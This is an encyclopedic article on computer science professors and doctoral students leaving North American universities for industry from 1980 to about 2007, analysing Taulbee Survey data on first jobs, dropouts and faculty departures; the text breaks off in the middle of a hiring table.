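# The movement of computer science professors and doctoral students from universities to industry in the 1990s and 2000s, and its effects on research

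## Departments, doctorates and company laboratories before 1990

In the 1990s and 2000s, technology companies hired many computer science professors, new PhDs and doctoral students who had not finished their degrees from universities in the United States and Canada. Heads of university departments warned that the field was "eating its seed corn". Companies were hiring the people who would have trained the next generation, so everyone, including the companies, would later run short of trained people. Some people also worried, above all in machine learning, that researchers who moved to companies took up the companies' problems and that the rest of the field followed them.

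The seed-corn warning predates the 1990s. Computer science departments went through a similar episode around 1980, and people who raised the warning later reused its slogan, its theory of what goes wrong and its list of remedies.

### From doctoral student to professor

A student usually enters a PhD program with a bachelor's or master's degree, takes courses for a year or two, and then takes a qualifying examination. Those who pass spend the following years on a dissertation, a long piece of original research supervised by one professor. People who received American doctorates in computer science in 1989 had typically spent 6.4 years in graduate study, according to the National Academies' *Computing the Future* (1992). Research assistantships were the most common way of paying for those years. The wage normally comes out of a professor's grant, so a student often depends on one person for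 both guidance and money.

A new doctorate who wants to stay in a university looks for a tenure-track post as an assistant professor. After about six years, the university either grants a permanent job (tenure) or ends the appointment. In many sciences, people first spend some years in temporary postdoctoral research. In 1989, 68 percent of new doctorates in biology planned to do so, but only 11 percent of those in computing. Computing departments and companies were therefore competing for the same people as they finished graduate school.

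### Company laboratories

An industrial research laboratory is a company unit whose staff do research and often publish it. Bell Labs, part of the telephone company AT&T, produced the transistor and the Unix operating system. Researchers at IBM's San Jose laboratory developed the relational database. The copier company Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970, and its staff built an early personal computer with windows and a mouse. Such laboratories accounted for a small part of company spending. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) cites an estimate that in the early 1980s the computer industry spent seven dollars on development for every dollar on research, and that basic research made up about 2 percent of the total.

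Better equipment was one reason for researchers to join a company laboratory. A National Academies panel of the early 1980s found that the best universities roughly matched industry in raw computing power, but that few had the robot arms, speech hardware and very large numerical machines of the strong company laboratories. But researchers in industry were less sure of being free to publish. Research managers told the panel that patents and copyright protected software poorly, so most companies relied on secrecy, although some of the larger ones put more weight on publishing. According to the panel, companies also kept their chip-making methods secret, so universities never built up much expertise in them, which led to a shortage of trained people.

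Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program improves at a task by fitting itself to examples instead of following rules written for every case. A spam filter, for instance, can find the patterns that separate spam from ordinary mail in thousands of messages that people have already sorted, then apply those patterns to new mail. Around 1980 this was a small, academic subject. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of American university science, paid for a lot of the research through its theoretical computer science program, former program director Richards Adrion recalled in an oral history (Aspray 1990, *An Interview with W. Richards Adrion*). Research in artificial intelligence as a whole took place mostly in a few federally funded university centers, though the National Academies panel noted that corporate work was growing.

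### The alarm of 1980

From 1974, the heads of departments that granted computer science doctorates met every second summer at Snowbird, Utah. Their organization also ran the Taulbee Survey, a yearly count of new PhDs and their jobs that Orrin Taulbee of the University of Pittsburgh had begun in 1970 (Aspray 1998, *Computing Research Association*). Fifty-six of the 83 departments sent someone to the July 1980 meeting. The attendees wrote a report there, *A Discipline in Crisis*, which appeared in June 1981 in the journal of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's main professional society, alongside the *ACM president's letter*.

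According to the report, which Eric Roberts quotes at length in Stanford University's *What happened during the downturn in the 1980s?*, American and Canadian universities produced 248 computer science doctorates in 1979. Fewer than 100 of those graduates chose academic careers, although more than 650 academic posts were available. Taulbee figures compiled by the National Research Council show that 137 of the 242 new graduates whose employment was known took academic jobs in 1975. Output had stayed flat since then, while the share going into academic jobs had fallen by more than a quarter.

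Peter Denning's president's letter, *Eating Our Seed Corn* (1981), reported that in the 1979–80 hiring season, 53 departments had an average of 3.6 posts to fill, half of them vacated and half new, and filled 2.5. Denning said the title phrase was already everywhere. *Business Week* had used it in November 1980, when it complained that industry was recruiting both the faculty and the students who would have become faculty.

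The 53 departments filled an average of 2.5 out of 3.6 open posts, more than one would expect in a market with six or seven vacancies per candidate. This must be partly because doctorate-granting departments held fewer than half of the vacancies. At 3.6 each, all 83 would have had about 300 of the 650 openings, with the rest at colleges and smaller universities. The 53 departments also made about 130 appointments, more than the number of new doctorates entering academia each year, so some of their recruits must have come from other departments, other disciplines or companies. Doctorate-granting departments were short of people, but the shortage was much worse at colleges and smaller universities. Wellesley College, where Roberts chaired the department, made six offers in 1982–83 before anyone accepted one.

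### Four movements under one name

"Flight to industry" covers four different movements, and they do different amounts of damage.

Some doctoral students leave before they finish, so universities lose possible professors and companies lose possible PhD researchers. This movement is the hardest to measure because these students appear on no list of graduates. Others take company jobs after the universities have finished training them, and the universities lose future teachers. The Taulbee Survey counts these graduates every year.

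When a professor resigns, the department loses a teacher and a supervisor, and usually some grant money. It loses less when a professor goes on leave or takes a joint appointment (a university post and a company post at once), and the professor may come back. The National Academies panel recommended more movement of this second kind, and asked for money to fund sabbatical visits both to and from industry.

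Harvard's situation in April 1982 shows how easily different kinds of movement can be confused. The Harvard Crimson reported that junior faculty earned $18,000 a year and could start in industry at $45,000. Yet Thomas Cheatham, a professor of computer science, could not recall any tenured colleague in applied sciences leaving for a company. The fear he described was about promising students skipping graduate school and new doctorates going straight to industry. The only departure in the story was that of Edward Clarke, an assistant professor who was leaving for considerably higher pay at Carnegie Mellon University. His move would count as a vacancy at Harvard, but it should not count as a loss to academia, since he was going to train students elsewhere. Denning's figure of 1.8 vacated posts per department is ambiguous in the same way because it does not separate resignations to industry from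 retirements and moves between universities.

Some professors move to companies because they were denied tenure rather than because a company lured them away. When the National Research Council surveyed department heads for *Academic Careers for Experimental Computer Scientists and Engineers* (1994), its questionnaire had separate columns for people who left after being denied tenure and people who left with tenure or good prospects of it.

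### The argument as a chain

The seed-corn argument says more than that companies hire a lot of people. It describes a loop:

1. Companies hire people who teach in universities, or who would have.
2. Departments end up with too few teachers for their students.
3. The remaining professors teach more, and have less time for research and for doctoral students.
4. More professors leave, and fewer students want to become professors.
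5. Universities produce fewer doctorates, so the shortage of teachers gets worse.

Kent Curtis, who managed computer research funding at the NSF, explained in *Computer Manpower* (1982) why the market would not simply correct the universities' shortage of computer science faculty. He thought industry had no crisis, because companies could hire physicists and mathematicians and retrain them, and were doing so in large numbers. Universities would accept only people with PhDs, who were scarce, and they responded to the shortage in ways that made faculty jobs worse. Graduate students looked at their professors and saw "harassment, frustration, and too few rewards".

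Company hiring can be counted, at least for new doctorates and professors. The shortage of teachers can be counted too, but its cause is harder to establish. According to the Snowbird report, the number of computer science faculty with PhDs in the United States rose from 805 in 1975 to 837 in 1979. Over the same four years, undergraduate demand grew by 15 to 20 percent a year, or about 75 to 100 percent in total. Departments would have been badly short of teachers even if nobody had resigned, but industry made it hard for them to catch up.

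There is decent evidence that teaching loads rose. Curtis cites an NSF survey in which 80 percent of universities had raised teaching loads, 66 percent were using more graduate assistants or part-time staff, and 35 percent reported that faculty had less opportunity for research. The survey covered engineering departments, including computer science departments in engineering schools, and Curtis judged that the results also held for the rest of computing.

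The evidence is weakest for the claim that heavy loads led professors to leave. In another NSF survey, on faculty mobility, the top reason was what Curtis calls "institutional disincentives" (uncertain tenure, heavy teaching and the struggle to get money for a conference trip). Research opportunities came second and salary only third. This ranking fits the claim, but it relies on the reasons people gave. A proper test would compare departments with heavy and light loads to see which lost more professors.

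Doctorates are easy to count, but a fall in their number appears years after its cause. A student who entered graduate school in 1980 would graduate in about 1986, so difficulty hiring professors in 1980 could not affect the number of doctorates until well into the decade.

### The response, and what it left undone

The department heads asked for research equipment as good as industry's, full funding for doctoral students, and more faculty posts. They quickly got a fair amount of what they asked for, according to a late-1990s history by the Computing Research Association, the successor to the Snowbird organization.

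A 1978 NSF workshop had already led to *Rejuvenating experimental computer science*, a report by Bell, Galler and colleagues on the poor state of university laboratories. The group included people from IBM, Bell Labs and the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. In 1981 the NSF started its Coordinated Experimental Research program, partly to help departments keep good faculty. The program spent $53.9 million through 1985, most of it on equipment shared by several projects. The NSF and companies also set up new support for doctoral students, and several companies supported only students who committed to academic careers. For a time, companies also cooperated to limit raiding of departments.

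Universities added posts and looked for people to fill them. In the summer of 1984, nearly 400 faculty members from mathematics, physics, chemistry and other subjects took courses to learn to teach computing. The courses ran from two weeks to three years part-time. Many departments also turned undergraduates away, which the Snowbird report had advised against. In the mid-1980s, Berkeley admitted only students with a perfect 4.0 grade average to the major. Roberts left Wellesley for a research laboratory after finding that such limits made students competitive and angry and made teaching less enjoyable.

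The number of doctorates grew in the 1980s, despite fears that it would collapse. By 1990 universities were producing about 1,000 a year, which the Computing Research Association describes as a quadrupling. That probably overstates the growth, because the later total appears to include computer engineering and the earlier one did not. For computer science alone, the Taulbee counts in *Computing the Future* still nearly tripled, from 230 in 1981 to 625 in 1989. The universities that granted computing doctorates in 1989 also had more faculty, with 2,660 PhDs working in the field that year compared with 1,091 in 1977. *The 1988 snowbird report* opened by describing the severe crisis as "behind us".

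It is less clear that the remedies ended the crisis. Doctorates began to climb after 1984, from 256 that year to 326 in 1985 and 412 in 1986. Most of these graduates had started graduate school around 1979 or 1980, before the first equipment grants, so the grants may have kept them from leaving but cannot have drawn most of them in. The pressure from undergraduates also eased, for reasons that are disputed. Aspray (1997), in *The 1980s All Over Again?*, wrote that the crisis was perhaps "weathered" rather than resolved, partly because the microcomputer lost its novelty and fewer students wanted to enter the field. Roberts thinks student interest never faded and that departments pushed the students out. The severity of the admission limits supports Roberts's view, but *Computing the Future* found no consensus on the cause in 1992. On either account, the relief came partly from having fewer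 students to teach, and it would last only as long as enrollment stayed low.

Other problems outlasted the decade. Funding for research and graduate students did not keep up with the new posts. In 1989, computing still needed over 11,000 more teachers to match the ratio of degrees to faculty in science and engineering as a whole. The recovery also favored universities that trained PhDs. Between 1977 and 1989, the share of their computing faculty with doctorates in computing rose from 33 to 55 percent, while the share elsewhere rose only from 23 to 26 percent.

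The drift to industry had not reversed by 1990. Academic employers hired 343 new doctoral graduates that year, two and a half times as many as in 1975, but their share of graduates with known jobs had fallen from 57 to 40 percent. Growth in the total number of doctorates had hidden this decline. Some graduates around 1990 even complained that there were too few academic posts, at least at the leading research universities. Then the Web brought undergraduates back to the field, doctoral output stopped growing, and in 1998–99 concern returned that industry was hiring away the people needed to train the next generation.

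## Where doctoral students went: department surveys, 1985 to 2007

The Taulbee Survey is the best record of how many young computer scientists went to companies in the 1990s and 2000s. It is quite good on the first jobs of PhD graduates but much weaker on students who dropped out, who were the main concern in the alarm of 1998.

### How the survey works

Every fall the Computing Research Association (CRA) sends a questionnaire to the departments in the United States and Canada that grant doctorates in computer science or computer engineering. Departments, rather than graduates, fill it in. According to Bizot's *Tracking PhD Graduates in Computing* (2011), each department reports the gender, citizenship and research area of each person who received a PhD and, as far as it knows, where the previous year's graduates are working. Most answers arrive by January, so they describe jobs held within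 about a year of the degree.

"Academia" in these figures includes postdoctoral and other temporary research posts as well as faculty posts. "Industry" is even broader. Zweben (1999) pointed out in *Seed Corn at the Millennium* that CRA did not separate industrial research laboratories from start-ups or ordinary product development. A graduate who joined Bell Labs and kept publishing therefore counts the same as one who stopped doing research.

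Response rates were high for such surveys, but they fell. Andrews (1994) reported a rate of 92 percent in *1993-1994 CRA Taulbee Survey*, down from 94 percent a year earlier, and blamed the drop on a questionnaire that had grown from four pages to ten. The rate was 91 percent the next year, then dropped to 81 percent in the 1995/96 survey and stayed near 80 percent for the following decade. Computer engineering departments responded much less often. Bryant and Vardi (2002) reported in *2000-2001 Taulbee Survey* that only 8 of 28 had answered, partly because many belonged to electrical engineering departments that kept no separate statistics.

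The list of departments also grew, from 162 in 1996/97 to 235 in 2005/06. When different departments answer each year, a total can rise or fall even if no department has changed. CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* deals with this by drawing most trends only from departments that answered every year. The older figures include departments that did not, so small year-to-year changes in them mean little.

### First jobs

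In *CRA Taulbee Trends*, Vegso combined the survey's results on first jobs into one series. The table shows selected years and groups together all academic jobs in the United States and Canada. The remaining few percent of graduates worked in government or for themselves.

| Year of PhD | Industry | Academia | Outside US and Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984/85 | 34% | 50% | 10% |
| 1988/89 | 34% | 53% | 9% |
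| 1991/92 | 41% | 37% | 16% |
| 1993/94 | 38% | 36% | 18% |
| 1994/95 | 41% | 35% | 16% |
| 1995/96 | 49% | 36% | 9% |
| 1996/97 | 54% | 36% | 5% |
| 2000/01 | 49% | 43% | 4% |
| 2001/02 | 39% | 54% | 5% |
| 2002/03 | 29% | 63% | 4% |
| 2004/05 | 41% | 44% | 12% |
| 2006/07 | 54% | 33% | 10% |

Most of the decline in academia's share of new PhDs came before the Web became commercial. That share fell by 16 percentage points between the graduates of 1988/89 and those of 1991/92, while the shares going to industry and to jobs abroad each rose by 7. In the mid-1990s, industry's share rose from 38 to 54 percent, but academia's share did not change. The share of graduates who left the continent fell by almost as much as industry's share rose.

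Richard Kieburtz, a professor who had just spent two years running a computing research division at the NSF, noticed this at the time. He wrote in CRA's *IT companies heavily courting CS grads* that the number of academic jobs had stayed roughly constant from 1993 to 1996 while companies hired more people every year. He presumed that most of the graduates who used to go abroad were foreign students returning home, and that attractive offers now kept more of them in North America. These figures are net changes, so some foreign graduates may have taken academic jobs that Americans would otherwise have filled. Still, they do not show companies drawing large numbers of new doctorates away from universities in those years.

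The surveys give even less evidence of a shift to industry during the dot-com boom, the surge in internet company shares and hiring in the late 1990s. Academia's share rose from 36 to 43 percent in that period. Raw counts that Henry Walker of Grinnell College collected for seven of the survey years show that 111 new doctorates took tenure-track jobs in PhD-granting departments in 1996/97 and 172 did in 1998/99. Undergraduate enrollment in computing was growing rapidly, and departments were hiring as many teachers as they could get.

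The best evidence in the series that company hiring had limited university hiring comes from the years after the crash. The number of new doctorates going to companies or working for themselves fell from 377 in 2000/01 to 225 in 2002/03, while the number going to PhD-granting departments rose from 294 to 434. Tenure-track posts made up 100 of those 140 extra jobs, so departments were not just giving people temporary posts until the market recovered. Bryant and Vardi reported that departments had been planning to expand their faculties by 21 percent over two years. Departments filled many more of these planned posts with new doctorates once companies were hiring fewer.

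Industry's share then climbed back to 54 percent by 2006/07, the same as ten years earlier. Departments reported 1,775 doctorates that year, about twice the 877 reported in 2002/03. Universities in the United States and Canada hired almost as many graduates as in 2002/03 (461, compared with 472), but their share fell by almost half because most of the additional graduates went to companies and some went abroad.

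The mix of academic jobs got worse for people who wanted to become professors. Tenure-track appointments of new doctorates in PhD-granting departments fell from 257 to 166. Zweben (2007), in *2005-2006 Taulbee Survey*, linked the weak hiring to falling undergraduate numbers. Total enrollment in bachelor's programs had fallen by more than 40 percent in four years, and faculties had shrunk by 4 percent in one year. However, about a third of the tenure-track posts that departments advertised that year went unfilled, so competition with companies, or the departments' own choosiness, must also have limited hiring.

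For scale, CRA counted 61.7 percent of the US doctorates of 2024/25 with known employment in industry and 32.2 percent in academia.

### The graduates nobody could trace

Vegso's percentages leave out graduates whose jobs the department did not know, about 15 to 20 percent in a typical year. That is a lot of people. In CRA's *2006-2007 Taulbee Survey* (2008), 319 of the 1,775 new doctorates were untraced, or 18 percent. The 54 percent in industry is therefore a share of the other 82 percent, which comes to about 44 percent of all graduates. If none of the untraced people went to industry, 44 percent is the true figure. If they all did, it is 62 percent. (The raw count of 762 industry jobs gives slightly lower limits, 43 and 61 percent, since Vegso also left out the unemployed and apparently a few others.)

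The true figure is probably well inside that range. Of the 319 untraced graduates, 189 were also listed under "other" or unknown specialties, a column that held only a quarter of all graduates. Departments that did not report what their graduates had studied often did not report where they worked either. This looks more like careless form-filling than like graduates going to companies without being recorded. If so, the untraced graduates may have gone to industry at about the same rate as the rest.

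Industry's share of graduates fell between 1996/97 and 2002/03 and rose again by 2006/07, although the exact size of both changes is uncertain. If every 2002/03 graduate listed as untraced or unemployed had gone to a company, industry's share for that year would have been 41 percent. Even if no untraced graduates from the other two years worked in industry, its share was at least 49 percent for 1996/97 and at least 43 percent for 2006/07.

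### The jump of 1995/96

Industry's share rose by 8 percentage points between the graduates of 1994/95 and those of 1995/96, but CRA had just changed the survey form, so the rise may not be real. According to *1995-1996 CRA Taulbee Survey* (Andrews 1997), the new form listed ten specialties instead of six and split the single row for jobs in PhD-granting departments into separate rows for faculty, researchers, postdocs and other positions. The response rate also fell by 10 percentage points that year.

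Companies really were hiring a larger share of the graduates. Neither change to the form altered the industry row, and industry's share rose by another 5 points the following year, when CRA kept the new format and response held steady. NSF figures cited by Zweben show a similar increase. Among new PhDs with plans for work in the United States, the share going to industry rose from 43 percent in 1994 to 50 percent in 1996. The Taulbee share, leaving out graduates who went abroad, rose from about 46 to 54 percent over the same two years.

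The changed form may also have distorted the split between types of academic department. In that same year, the share of graduates going to PhD-granting departments rose from 26 to 31 percent, while the share going to computing departments without doctoral programs fell from 8 to 3 percent. These opposite 5-point changes would be expected if respondents had moved some people from one academic row to another. For instance, when the form had only one row for PhD-granting departments, some respondents may have put postdocs or lecturers in a different row.

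Zweben called the decline in graduates going to non-doctoral departments, which taught most of the country's computing undergraduates, "quite alarming". The share stayed at 3 or 4 percent until 2001, so hiring there was low during the boom, but some of the apparent collapse may be due to how graduates were counted.

### Differences between specialties

The survey had no column for machine learning or data mining in these years. Data mining, the search for usable patterns in very large databases, had emerged as a field around 1990. Graduates in either field could be counted under artificial intelligence or databases, and the figures in those two columns were quite different.

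The table shows the share of graduates with known outcomes who went to industry in the United States and Canada, calculated from CRA's counts for 2000/01, 2001/02 and 2006/07. The totals include graduates in other and unknown specialties, which the table doesn't list separately.

| Specialty | 2000/01 | 2001/02 | 2006/07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and architecture | 66% | 58% (38 of 65) | 69% |
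| Databases and information systems | 56% | 51% (39 of 77) | 57% |
| Software engineering | 48% | 45% (20 of 44) | 56% |
| Programming languages | 57% | 43% (17 of 40) | 61% |
| Graphics and human interfaces | 41% | 40% (26 of 65) | 51% |
| Scientific computing | 31% | 32% (11 of 34) | 35% |
| Operating systems and networks | 61% | 32% (30 of 95) | 61% |
| Artificial intelligence and robotics | 38% | 30% (39 of 129) | 42% |
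| Theory and algorithms | 31% | 25% (18 of 73) | 36% |
| All graduates | 49% | 38% (264 of 691) | 52% |

In 2001/02, artificial intelligence graduates went to industry less often than average, and database graduates more often. The groups were small, so the gaps of 8 and 12 points could partly be luck. But artificial intelligence was also about 10 points below average in both 2000/01 and 2006/07, and databases were above average in both years.

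Artificial intelligence was no better than other specialties at replacing its professors. Of its 129 graduates in 2001/02, 35 (27 percent) took tenure-track posts in PhD-granting departments, the same share as for all graduates and slightly below the 30 percent for databases. Artificial intelligence graduates were more likely to take temporary research jobs. Thirty percent became postdocs or researchers in those departments, compared with 19 percent of all graduates and 9 percent of those in databases. Some of these people presumably went to companies a few years later, but the survey did not follow them.

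After the dot-com crash, the number of new PhDs in operating systems and networks who went to industry dropped from 86 to 30 in one year, accounting for more than half of the total decline in industry hiring. Industry hired only six fewer new PhDs in artificial intelligence. This suggests that the dot-com companies' demand was not concentrated in artificial intelligence, which fits what universities reported during the boom. Peter Freeman and William Aspray wrote in the Computing Research Association's 1999 study of information technology workers that departments were severely short of faculty in networking, databases and software engineering.

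### The alarm over students who left

None of these tables include students who quit to take a job or, in a few cases, to found a company. The survey counted those who left with a master's degree among the master's graduates, so they appeared to have completed their studies successfully.

In the mid-1990s, the public worry was that there were too many PhDs. *The New York Times* reported in July 1995 that the supply of doctorates exceeded demand in many sciences and that computer science was the worst case. Freeman (1995) disputed this claim in *Flawed report on Ph.D. production creates stir*. Around the same time, departments reported almost 25 percent fewer new doctoral students than a year earlier. Andrews (1997) thought, in *1994-1995 CRA Taulbee Survey*, that this might be a reaction to the job market.

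Two years later, Kieburtz described a shortage. New bachelor's graduates were putting off graduate school because they were getting job offers that reached the $60,000 range. Companies with "exciting work to do" were recruiting doctoral students out of the laboratory. Departments had begun to offer signing bonuses to new students, which Kieburtz thought useless to the field as a whole because they mostly affected which department students chose once they had already decided on graduate school.

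In June 1998, *The New York Times* article *Computer Industry Luring Students Into Dropping Out* (Bronner, 1998) reported that computer science departments across the country were losing graduate students and growing numbers of undergraduates to companies, and that applications to doctoral programs had dropped sharply. It quoted Peter Denning, who repeated his seed-corn warning of 1981.

Bronner's article grouped undergraduates who left for $40,000 jobs with doctoral students who had passed the qualifying examination, although the undergraduates were unlikely to become professors anyway and the doctoral students might well have done so. Its claim about applications is also hard to reconcile with the enrollment figures. The *1996-1997 CRA Taulbee Survey* (Kozen and Zweben, 1998) reported that departments took in about 26 percent more new doctoral students in 1996 than in 1995, and another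 7 percent more in 1997. Both could be true if departments accepted a larger share of a smaller pool, but then the damage would be to the quality of students, which nobody measured.

Freeman and Aspray reported the best-known statistic behind the alarm, a fall in annual doctorates from 1,074 in 1990/91 to 894 in 1996/97. They also listed symptoms that matched those of 1980, such as able students leaving with only a master's degree, large classes and professors avoiding high-pressure teaching jobs. Job advertisements in CRA's newsletter had doubled in two years. Freeman and Aspray saw only early signs of a second seed-corn crisis, and said the research community was waiting for better data.

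Freeman and Aspray thought some conditions had improved since 1980. Universities now had computing facilities closer to those in industry, and a healthy program of experimental research. But academic research had become more short-term and more like company research, which gave people one less reason to stay in universities. And so many kinds of companies now hired computer scientists that they could hardly agree to limit their hiring, as some had in the 1980s.

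Doctoral output had stopped growing, but the fall of 180 doctorates greatly exaggerates the decline. The 894 doctorates reported for 1996/97 came from 131 departments, and about 30 others did not report. A year earlier, Andrews had estimated that a similar number of missing departments had awarded about 100 doctorates. Adding 100 to the 1996/97 count gives roughly 1,000, which is also Walker's estimate for all departments. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) uses federal data, which do not depend on CRA's questionnaire, and puts American output at around 1,000 a year from 1997 to 2003, with little change.

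Flat output was still a problem because the number of new undergraduates in computing had jumped by about 40 percent in each of two consecutive years. The number of potential teachers per student was falling fast, as it had in the late 1970s. Companies were one possible cause of the flat output, and the small entering doctoral classes of the mid-1990s were another. Those students started when people feared a surplus of PhDs and would have been due to graduate around 2000, when departments reported only 881 doctorates.

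### Zweben's test

In September 1999, Stuart Zweben, who chaired the computer science department at Ohio State University and CRA's surveys committee, tried to find out whether more doctoral students were dropping out. He could not observe departures directly, so he used department reports of how many students started a PhD, passed the qualifying examination and graduated each year. If more students were leaving, the numbers at the later stages should shrink relative to those at the earlier stages.

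The students who enter, pass the qualifying examination and graduate in any one year are different groups. Zweben assumed that students typically took the examination in their second year and graduated about four years after passing it, so he compared one year's entrants with the next year's examination passes and the doctorates awarded four years after that. He also divided each number by the number of departments reporting, because that number changed from year to year.

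The number of new students per department had dropped from 1993 to 1995, then risen for three years to its late-1980s high. Examination passes had fallen since the early 1990s and had only begun to recover, so a shrinking proportion of entrants was passing. Zweben called this "worrisome" and counted it as a piece of evidence for a seed-corn problem.

Zweben noted, however, that the data could not show whether fewer students were taking the examination or more were failing it. Students might also have been taking it later, which would make a recent surge of entrants look like a surge of dropouts for a year or two. Only departures before the examination would support the explanation that companies were luring students away.

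The evidence that more students were leaving after the examination was even weaker. Doctorates per department had fallen from about eight in 1994/95 to 6.6 in 1998, but fewer passes in the early 1990s would have produced that decline even if no additional students had left. Zweben had heard many anecdotes about students leaving after the examination, and he wanted to check them against a count of students who reached a later stage, such as approval of a thesis proposal. CRA did not yet collect that count, but it was doing so by 2000.

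The averages per department could also fall even if nobody left an older program, because CRA was adding departments to its list and new doctoral programs are usually small. Zweben's partial answer was that passes had declined among the top-ranked departments as well as the rest. But the rankings had changed in 1995, so those groups did not contain the same departments throughout.

Zweben considered the trends in first jobs together with a small rise in professors leaving for non-academic work. He concluded that there might be a seed-corn problem but that "the evidence to date is weak", which seems fair given the data he had. He acknowledged that many colleagues felt the problem was far larger.

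### What happened when the boom ended

The crash also provided a rough test of whether company jobs had been leading people to skip doctoral programs or leave them early. If so, both should have become less common when the jobs disappeared.

The number of new doctoral students rose from 2,062 in the fall of 2000 to 2,702 a year later. Bryant and Vardi thought the failure of internet companies had persuaded many people with bachelor's and master's degrees to return to school. By 2002/03, total doctoral enrollment had reached 12,007, up by half from three years before. Over the same three years, the number of students passing the qualifying examination rose from 6.5 to 8.7 per department. Zweben and Aspray (2004), in *2002-2003 Taulbee Survey*, concluded that the slow economic recovery was both attracting students and leading more of them to pass the examination.

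Those students then graduated in record numbers, with 1,499 doctorates in 2005/06 and 1,775 in 2006/07. The National Academies report lists other likely causes besides the weak job market, including more research money, new fellowships and more students from China and India. So the boom probably kept some people from starting a PhD, but its effect cannot be separated from the others using the survey data. Any loss was also temporary. According to the seed-corn argument, heavy company hiring leaves fewer trained people some years later, but North American departments were producing record numbers of computing PhDs within a decade of the alarm.

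The later surveys are less helpful on whether students who had already started were more likely to quit during the boom, because the answer depends on whether one compares totals or averages per department. Departments reported 1,440 new doctoral students in 1997 and 849 doctorates about five years later, in 2001/02, or 59 doctorates for every 100 entrants. The same calculation for students who started in the fall of 2002, after the crash, gives 54, which suggests that the boom made no difference or even that students of the boom years were more likely to finish. But many more departments reported in 2001/02 than in 1997. Averages per department, as in Zweben's method, give about 43 for the boom-time students and 56 for the later ones, as one would expect if companies had been drawing students away. Determining which is right would require following the same students from entry to departure,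 which CRA's yearly totals do not allow.

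## How many professors left, and why: department counts and questionnaires

Professors who leave are easier to count than students who drop out, because a department knows when one resigns. The Taulbee Survey's figures show that few professors left for companies in any one year, even when companies were hiring heavily. The figures also show why department heads could sincerely believe they had a crisis.

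### The losses of 2000/01

Each department in the survey reports how many faculty it lost during the year and what became of them. The Computing Research Association's *2000-2001 CRA Taulbee Survey* gives this breakdown for a year in which internet shares were already falling but about half of new doctorates still went to industry:

| What happened | Faculty |
|---|---|
| Took an academic job elsewhere | 138 |
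| Took a nonacademic job | 64 |
| Retired | 62 |
| Died | 14 |
| Stayed, but went part-time | 22 |
| Other | 24 |
| Unknown | 11 |
| Total | 335 |

The departments had 5,344 faculty, so the 64 who took nonacademic jobs were 1.2 percent of the total. That total includes postdocs, researchers and teaching staff as well as professors. If all 64 came from the 3,854 people on the tenure track, the rate for that group was 1.7 percent.

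The number who went to companies may have been lower than 64, since a nonacademic job can also be in government. It may also have been higher, because some of the people under "other" and "unknown" could have joined companies, and some who went part-time could have been working for one. Adding all three groups gives 121 people, or 3.1 percent of the tenure track. The true figure is probably much closer to 64, because every unexplained case is unlikely to have been a move to industry. However, a professor who retired from a university and then joined a company would be counted only as a retirement.

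In the same year, 377 new PhDs joined companies or became self-employed, about six for every professor who took a nonacademic job. This was a greater reason to worry about the supply of future teachers than the professors' departures were.

### Before and after the crash

Bryant and Vardi counted faculty who died, retired or took nonacademic jobs as having left academia. The total for 2000/01 was 140, or 2.6 percent of faculty. They described the rate as very stable, at 2.3 to 2.6 percent over the past few years. The table continues their series and adds moves between universities.

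| Survey year | Left academia | Share of faculty | Moved to another university |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999/2000 | 115 | 2.3% | – |
| 2000/01 | 140 | 2.6% | 138 |
| 2001/02 | 89 | 1.6% | 108 |
| 2002/03 | 89 | 1.5% | 74 |
| 2003/04 | 75 | 1.3% | 87 |
| 2004/05 | 103 | about 1.7% | 61 |
| 2005/06 | 100 | about 1.7% | 74 |

(The last two percentages are estimates, which assume that total faculty stayed near 6,000.)

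Departures fell after 2000/01 mostly because fewer professors left for nonacademic jobs. Computing Research Association (2004) counted 22 such moves in 2002/03, down from 64 two years earlier. Deaths and retirements together fell only from 76 to 67. If 22 was a normal number, strong company hiring had been drawing about 40 additional people a year from these departments, or less than 1 percent of their faculty. But 22 may have been unusually low, because companies were cutting jobs at the time.

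In the late 1990s, total losses were 2.3 to 2.6 percent of faculty a year. If deaths and retirements accounted for a little over 1 percent, as they did in 2000/01 and 2002/03, then roughly 1 percent left for nonacademic jobs. At the 2000/01 rate, a faculty would lose about 6 percent of its members to such jobs in five years if nobody came back.

Figures from the mid-1990s are less useful because they combine every kind of loss. Andrews reported 252 faculty departures in the 1993/94 survey and 178 a year later. The first number is higher than the 229 of 2001/02 or the 209 of 2002/03, even though the Web had barely begun to create jobs. Universities were hardly growing at the time, and Andrews, in *CRA Taulbee Survey*, described academic computing as having reached a "steady state". Total turnover is therefore a poor guide to how many professors companies were hiring. In 1999, Zweben noted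 a small rise in departures, which followed a decline in the early 1990s, but he thought the numbers were too small to justify alarm.

In March 2003, *2001-2002 Taulbee Survey* (Vardi, Finin and Henderson, 2003) reported that the much-discussed retention problem "seems to have solved itself". Zweben and Aspray repeated the phrase a year later, when moves between universities had also fallen. That was a bit generous, since nothing prevented the problem from returning with the next boom. But departures from academia rose only modestly when company hiring recovered in the mid-2000s. Even that rise may not reflect moves to companies, because the total includes retirements.

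Company jobs also made up a smaller share of faculty losses in a much later boom. In the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, departures to industry were 7.5 percent of the losses reported in 2025. Nonacademic jobs made up 19 percent in 2000/01 and 11 percent in 2002/03. "Industry" is a narrower category than "nonacademic jobs", and the share also depends on how many people retire, so the lower figure doesn't show that professors in 2025 were less likely to leave for a company.

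### Who filled the posts

Departments hired 759 people in 2000/01, more than twice the 335 they lost. The difference of 424 roughly matches the growth in faculty, which was 8 percent, or about 400 people.

Most of those hired, at least 430 of the 759, must have been people other than new computing PhDs, because Bryant and Vardi found only 326 new graduates taking faculty positions. About 30 of these graduates seem to have gone to departments without doctoral programs, since only 294 joined departments that grant PhDs.

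Up to 138 of these hires could have been the professors who left one university for another. Another 179 were teaching faculty, and Bryant and Vardi thought some of them had no PhD. Departments also hired 108 postdocs, but only 56 new graduates were known to have become postdocs that year, so about half of the postdocs must have been older graduates, people from other fields or countries, or new graduates whom nobody had traced. Bryant and Vardi also noted that company laboratories were shrinking and reorganizing, and that some of their researchers were moving to universities.

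The difference is clearest on the tenure track. The table compares hiring in 2000/01 with hiring in the two post-crash years for which the survey published matching counts.

| | 2000/01 | 2002/03 | 2003/04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faculty hired | 759 | 607 | 608 |
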